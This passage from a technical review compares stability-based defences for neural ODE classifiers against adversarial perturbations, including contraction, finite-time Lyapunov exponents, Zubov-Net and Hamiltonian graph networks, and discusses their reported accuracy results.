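| Contracting Hamiltonian network | 92.38 | 89.01 | 89.76 | 81.30 | 86.33 | 85.68 |

The contracting network leads by 18 to 47 points under noise, but its clean accuracy is five to eight points below the residual network's, which is a large gap on such an easy dataset. The ranking of the other two networks changes from one depth to the next, so the results probably vary considerably between training runs. Zakwan and colleagues tested only random noise, so the experiment doesn't show whether the contracting network is robust to attacks.

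### Allowing a little expansion

A system that contracts everywhere cannot keep two classes at separate equilibria. Zakwan and colleagues acknowledge that all trajectories converge to a single equilibrium and that this may limit what the network can represent. They regard some limitation of this kind as unavoidable.

In *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) therefore aim for slow expansion instead of contraction. They study the dynamics dh/dt = σ(Ah + b), where the slope of the activation σ always lies between some positive m and 1. The Jacobian is DA, where D is a diagonal matrix of these slopes. If δ* is the largest logarithmic norm of DA over all such D, a perturbation grows by at most a factor of e^(δ*T) over time T.

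The slopes can turn a contracting matrix into an expanding one. For example, A = [[−1, 4], [−4, −1]] has a logarithmic norm of −1. If m = 0.1 and the slopes are 1 and 0.1, the Jacobian becomes [[−1, 4], [−0.4, −0.1]], with a logarithmic norm of 1.3. The bound for T = 1 then allows a perturbation to grow 3.7-fold.

De Marinis and colleagues choose a lower target for δ* and look for the smallest change to A that reaches it. For a change of fixed size, an inner loop finds the direction that lowers the logarithmic norm most. An outer loop adjusts the size until the logarithmic norm meets the target. In the example, shrinking both 4s to about 2.1 would lower δ* to 0.5 and the growth bound to 1.6, though a smaller change might also be enough.

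In *Stability of neural ordinary differential equations*, De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues recommend a moderate positive target for δ*, because forcing contraction can sharply reduce clean accuracy. Ordinary training does not reach such a target by itself, and they found that δ* was positive and not small in image classifiers. They report a significant gain against the fast gradient sign method on handwritten digits and FashionMNIST, but that attack takes a single step, so the gain needs confirmation with stronger attacks. The bound is more dependable than the attack results, but it covers only the ODE, and the feature extractor can still enlarge the perturbation before it reaches the ODE.

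Another compromise is to alternate contracting and expanding layers. In *Dynamical systems-based neural networks with increased robustness*, Murari and Sherry describe image classifiers of this kind that gained about as much robustness as purely contracting ones and could represent more functions. They still list the gap in clean accuracy between robust and unconstrained networks as an open problem.

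### Measuring the stretching before the network stops

The logarithmic norm describes the worst instant and the worst direction, so a bound based on it can be pessimistic. A finite-time Lyapunov exponent measures what happens over the whole interval from 0 to T. A small displacement δ(0) becomes Y(T)δ(0), where the matrix Y follows

dY/dt = J(h(t))Y, with Y(0) = I

Let Λ be the largest singular value of Y(T), which is the largest factor by which the dynamics stretch any small displacement from that starting state. The largest exponent is

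λ = (1/T) log Λ

The finite-time Lyapunov exponent λ is the largest average exponential growth rate of a displacement over a time T. It does not involve a Lyapunov function, despite its name. For the linear system x′ = Ax with A = [[−1, 5], [0, −1]], λ is 0.65 at T = 1 and −0.36 at T = 5. A displacement can therefore nearly double by time 1, but it shrinks to at most 17% of its initial length by time 5. Neither the eigenvalues of −1 nor the logarithmic norm of 1.5 shows this change from growth to decay.

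In *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Wöhrer mapped these exponents for two networks that separate a pair of interlocking crescents in the plane. In both networks, a ridge of high exponents followed the decision boundary. The dynamics straightened the curved boundary mostly early on, and later mainly moved the classes further apart.

Kuehn and Wöhrer then penalised the largest exponent wherever it exceeded 0.05. Applying the penalty over the whole interval from 0 to 10 slowed the dynamics but hardly changed the classification, because the final layer compensated with larger weights. Uniform contraction is useless for the same reason. Penalising only the interval from 0 to 2 worked better in the first network. It widened the strip of uncertain predictions around the boundary while the network still separated the classes. It also took less computation.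 The work of computing the penalty's gradient grows with the square of the interval's length, so a fifth of the interval takes about a twenty-fifth of the computation.

Kuehn and Wöhrer think the wider strip improves robustness because the network no longer gives confident wrong answers to attacked inputs near the boundary. But making the boundary less sharp does not necessarily move it away from the data. If the boundary stays in place, the same perturbation still changes the label, though with less confidence.

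### High exponents do not always mark the boundary

Whether the exponents form a ridge at the decision boundary depends on where in the network one measures them. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, prove this for two classes with equally wide Gaussian distributions. Let r be the signed distance from the boundary, and suppose the correct probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−4r)). The slope of this probability is 1 at the boundary and 0.07 at r = 1, so its exponents peak at the boundary. But a network trained with cross-entropy computes the probability from the score 4r, whose slope is 4 everywhere, so the exponents of the score are constant even though the boundary is the same.

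Training with squared error instead gives the score tanh(2r), which does have a ridge at the boundary. Kuehn and Wöhrer used squared error, which may have contributed to the ridges they saw.

Panahi and colleagues show that for three symmetrically placed Gaussian classes, the exponents have a local minimum on the boundary between two classes where each of those two has a probability between 1/3 and about 0.379, which is near the point where all three classes meet. Further out, the exponents again have a local maximum on the boundary.

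Hidden states can also stretch in directions that the classifier ignores. In one of Panahi and colleagues' examples, the stretching that affects the score falls from 1 at the boundary to 0.42 at a distance of 1 from it, while the total stretching rises from 1.01 to 2.04. A penalty on the hidden states' exponents would act mostly on movement that cannot change the answer.

They therefore fine-tuned a small network, also on two crescents, to stop this irrelevant stretching and concentrate the rest at the boundary. For comparison, they continued training a second copy of the same pretrained network with ordinary cross-entropy for just as long. In that copy, 924 of 4,813 test points had more hidden stretching than their nearest boundary points, compared with 6 in the fine-tuned network, whose classification accuracy was almost unchanged.

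This is nearly the opposite of what Kuehn and Wöhrer recommend, since they flatten the ridge at the boundary.

### The stretching has to go somewhere

A flow with several attracting equilibria has to stretch distances somewhere between them, and the amount of stretching has a lower bound. If p and q are two of the equilibria, the flow turns the straight line of starting states between them into a curve. Since p and q do not move, the curve is at least as long as the line, so the average stretching factor along the line is at least 1. If the dynamics shrink 80% of the line to almost nothing, the remaining 20% has to stretch at least about fivefold on average.

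Faster convergence therefore confines the stretching to a narrower band around the border between the regions of attraction. For instance, if the network follows dx/dt = x − x³ and stops at time 3, small displacements grow only when the starting state is within 0.13 of the border. The stretching is harmless if the features of real images lie outside the band and the attacker cannot push them into it. A designer should therefore check where the stretching occurs relative to the data, as well as how much there is.

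Low exponents at the data are not enough to answer this question. A common estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, which Panahi and colleagues also use, divides the score by its slope. For the score 4r this gives r, the true distance. For tanh(2r) at r = 1 it gives 6.8, almost seven times the true distance, because the slope is low at that point and rises only near the boundary. A network that stretches inputs only near the boundary can therefore look very stable at every training image even when the boundary is close by. The low slope also weakens the gradients that an attacker would follow.

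Stronger convergence can even reduce robustness. Zubov-Net was less accurate on both clean and perturbed inputs when W had to fall at least as fast as Zubov's equation specifies, rather than at exactly that rate. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that Luo and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 without the separation loss.

| Condition on W | Mean rate of change of W | Clean | Glass blur | PGD | Average of ten perturbations |
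|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rate | −0.4 | 90.74 | 75.11 | 58.36 | 65.72 |
| At least that fast | −0.8 | 89.81 | 70.52 | 57.63 | 64.33 |

Accuracy dropped under all ten perturbations, mostly by small amounts, with glass blur the main exception. The average drop of 1.4 points is larger than the 1.2 points gained by adding the consistency loss to a network trained only to classify.

Under Zubov's equation, W reaches 1 exactly at the edge of the region of attraction. An inequality guarantees only that the region described by W lies inside the true one, so the looser condition also weakens the match between the classifier and the dynamics. This weaker match, rather than the speed itself, may be the cause. Either explanation counts against simply making V fall faster, as a larger c does in a Lyapunov loss or a projection.

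### Conserving energy instead of losing it

Zhao and colleagues object to Lyapunov stability for a different reason: the dynamics can destroy the features that distinguish the classes faster than they destroy the perturbation. Their example is

dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = −5y

Suppose a clean state starts at (0, 1), and an attacker moves it to (0.01, 1). By time 2, the perturbation in x has shrunk to 0.0014, but the useful signal in y has shrunk to 0.00005. The perturbation was a hundredth the size of the signal and is now about 30 times its size. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a linear classifier will fail if the network runs long enough. This is true of a classifier chosen in advance. A classifier trained on states at time 2 could recover the original decision boundary, but it would have to weight y, relative to x, about 3,000 times as heavily as a classifier applied at the start.

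Their alternative, HANG, gives every node of a graph a feature vector q and a "momentum" vector p, and a graph network computes the total energy H. The state follows Hamilton's equations:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

The energy is constant, because the two contributions to its rate of change cancel:

dH/dt = ∂H/∂q · ∂H/∂p − ∂H/∂p · ∂H/∂q = 0

Zhao and colleagues argue that this global constraint absorbs local attacks and keeps the features of different classes from merging. But constant energy does not limit the distance between two trajectories. The dynamics dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = y conserve the product xy, yet a displacement in y grows 2.7-fold by time 1. Hamiltonian flows also preserve volume, so a flow that shrinks perturbations in one direction must enlarge them in another.

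The experimental results were nevertheless impressive. The attacker adds up to 60 fake papers to Cora, a dataset of research papers linked by citations, and chooses their features and links. In a black-box attack, the attacker designs the fake papers using another network, and in a white-box attack, using the defended network itself. PGD sets the fake papers' features, and TDGIA also looks for weak points in the graph. GRAND is the diffusion network whose features can all converge to one point, and HANG-quad is a version of HANG that also has Lyapunov-stable equilibria. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

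| Network | Clean | PGD, black-box | PGD, white-box | TDGIA, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAND | 87.53 | 39.65 | 36.02 | 14.72 |
| HANG | 87.13 | 78.37 | 67.69 | 64.54 |
| HANG-quad | 79.68 | 79.05 | 78.04 | 77.35 |

HANG is almost as accurate as GRAND on clean data and stays far more accurate under attack. HANG-quad is less accurate on clean data but seems almost immune to these attacks. Its equilibria are stable only in Lyapunov's weaker sense, because its dynamics conserve energy, so nearby states can stay close to an equilibrium but cannot converge to it.

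The immunity disappears when the attacker can add more papers. Under MetaGIA, a black-box attack that alternates between changing links and features, HANG-quad's accuracy was 76.01% with up to 100 fake papers, 18.21% with 120, 59.47% with 140 and 17.78% with 160. The limit on links rose with the limit on papers, so an attacker allowed 140 papers could have repeated the attack that succeeded with 120. The higher score at 140 therefore shows that the attack missed adversarial inputs, and the scores at smaller budgets may be too high for the same reason. HANG's accuracy declined more steadily, to 68.44% with 200 fake papers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that adding Lyapunov stability to energy conservation helps only against small changes to the graph.

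Energy conservation also seems unlikely to explain HANG's results. The main experiments used three Euler steps of length 1, and Euler's method does not conserve energy. For a simple frictionless oscillator, three such steps would multiply the energy by eight. On Citeseer, another citation dataset, HANG scored 72.31% under PGD with this solver and 70.57% with a solver designed for energy-conserving systems. If conservation were essential, the second solver should have done better.

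Results from image classifiers support the same conclusion. In Zakwan and colleagues' tests, the undamped Hamiltonian network did much worse under noise than the damped one. The skew-symmetric block was also based on preserving distances, and its robustness under PGD largely disappeared under other attacks. Something else in HANG's design may protect it, such as how it combines information from neighbouring nodes.

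### What an equilibrium still provides

If each class has its own attracting equilibrium, the network has several stable outputs. Global contraction allows only one in the long run, and an energy-conserving system never settles on any. The number of stable outputs matters less if the network stops early, but then the result depends on the stopping time T.

A Lyapunov function can also give guarantees for perturbations of a finite size, because trajectories along which V decreases stay inside a sublevel set of V, whatever the stopping time. A finite-time exponent cannot give such guarantees, because it describes only infinitesimal displacements around one trajectory, and nearby trajectories may behave differently. FI-ODE's certificates for CIFAR-10 rely on keeping the state inside such a set, but do not require it to converge.

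Contraction and Lyapunov functions can also be used together. The contraction bound holds inside any convex set that trajectories cannot leave, if the logarithmic norm is negative throughout it. A convex Lyapunov function provides such a set around each class's equilibrium. The dynamics could then contract within each class's set and expand only between these sets. To certify an image, a designer would still have to prove that no allowed perturbation moves its features out of the set.
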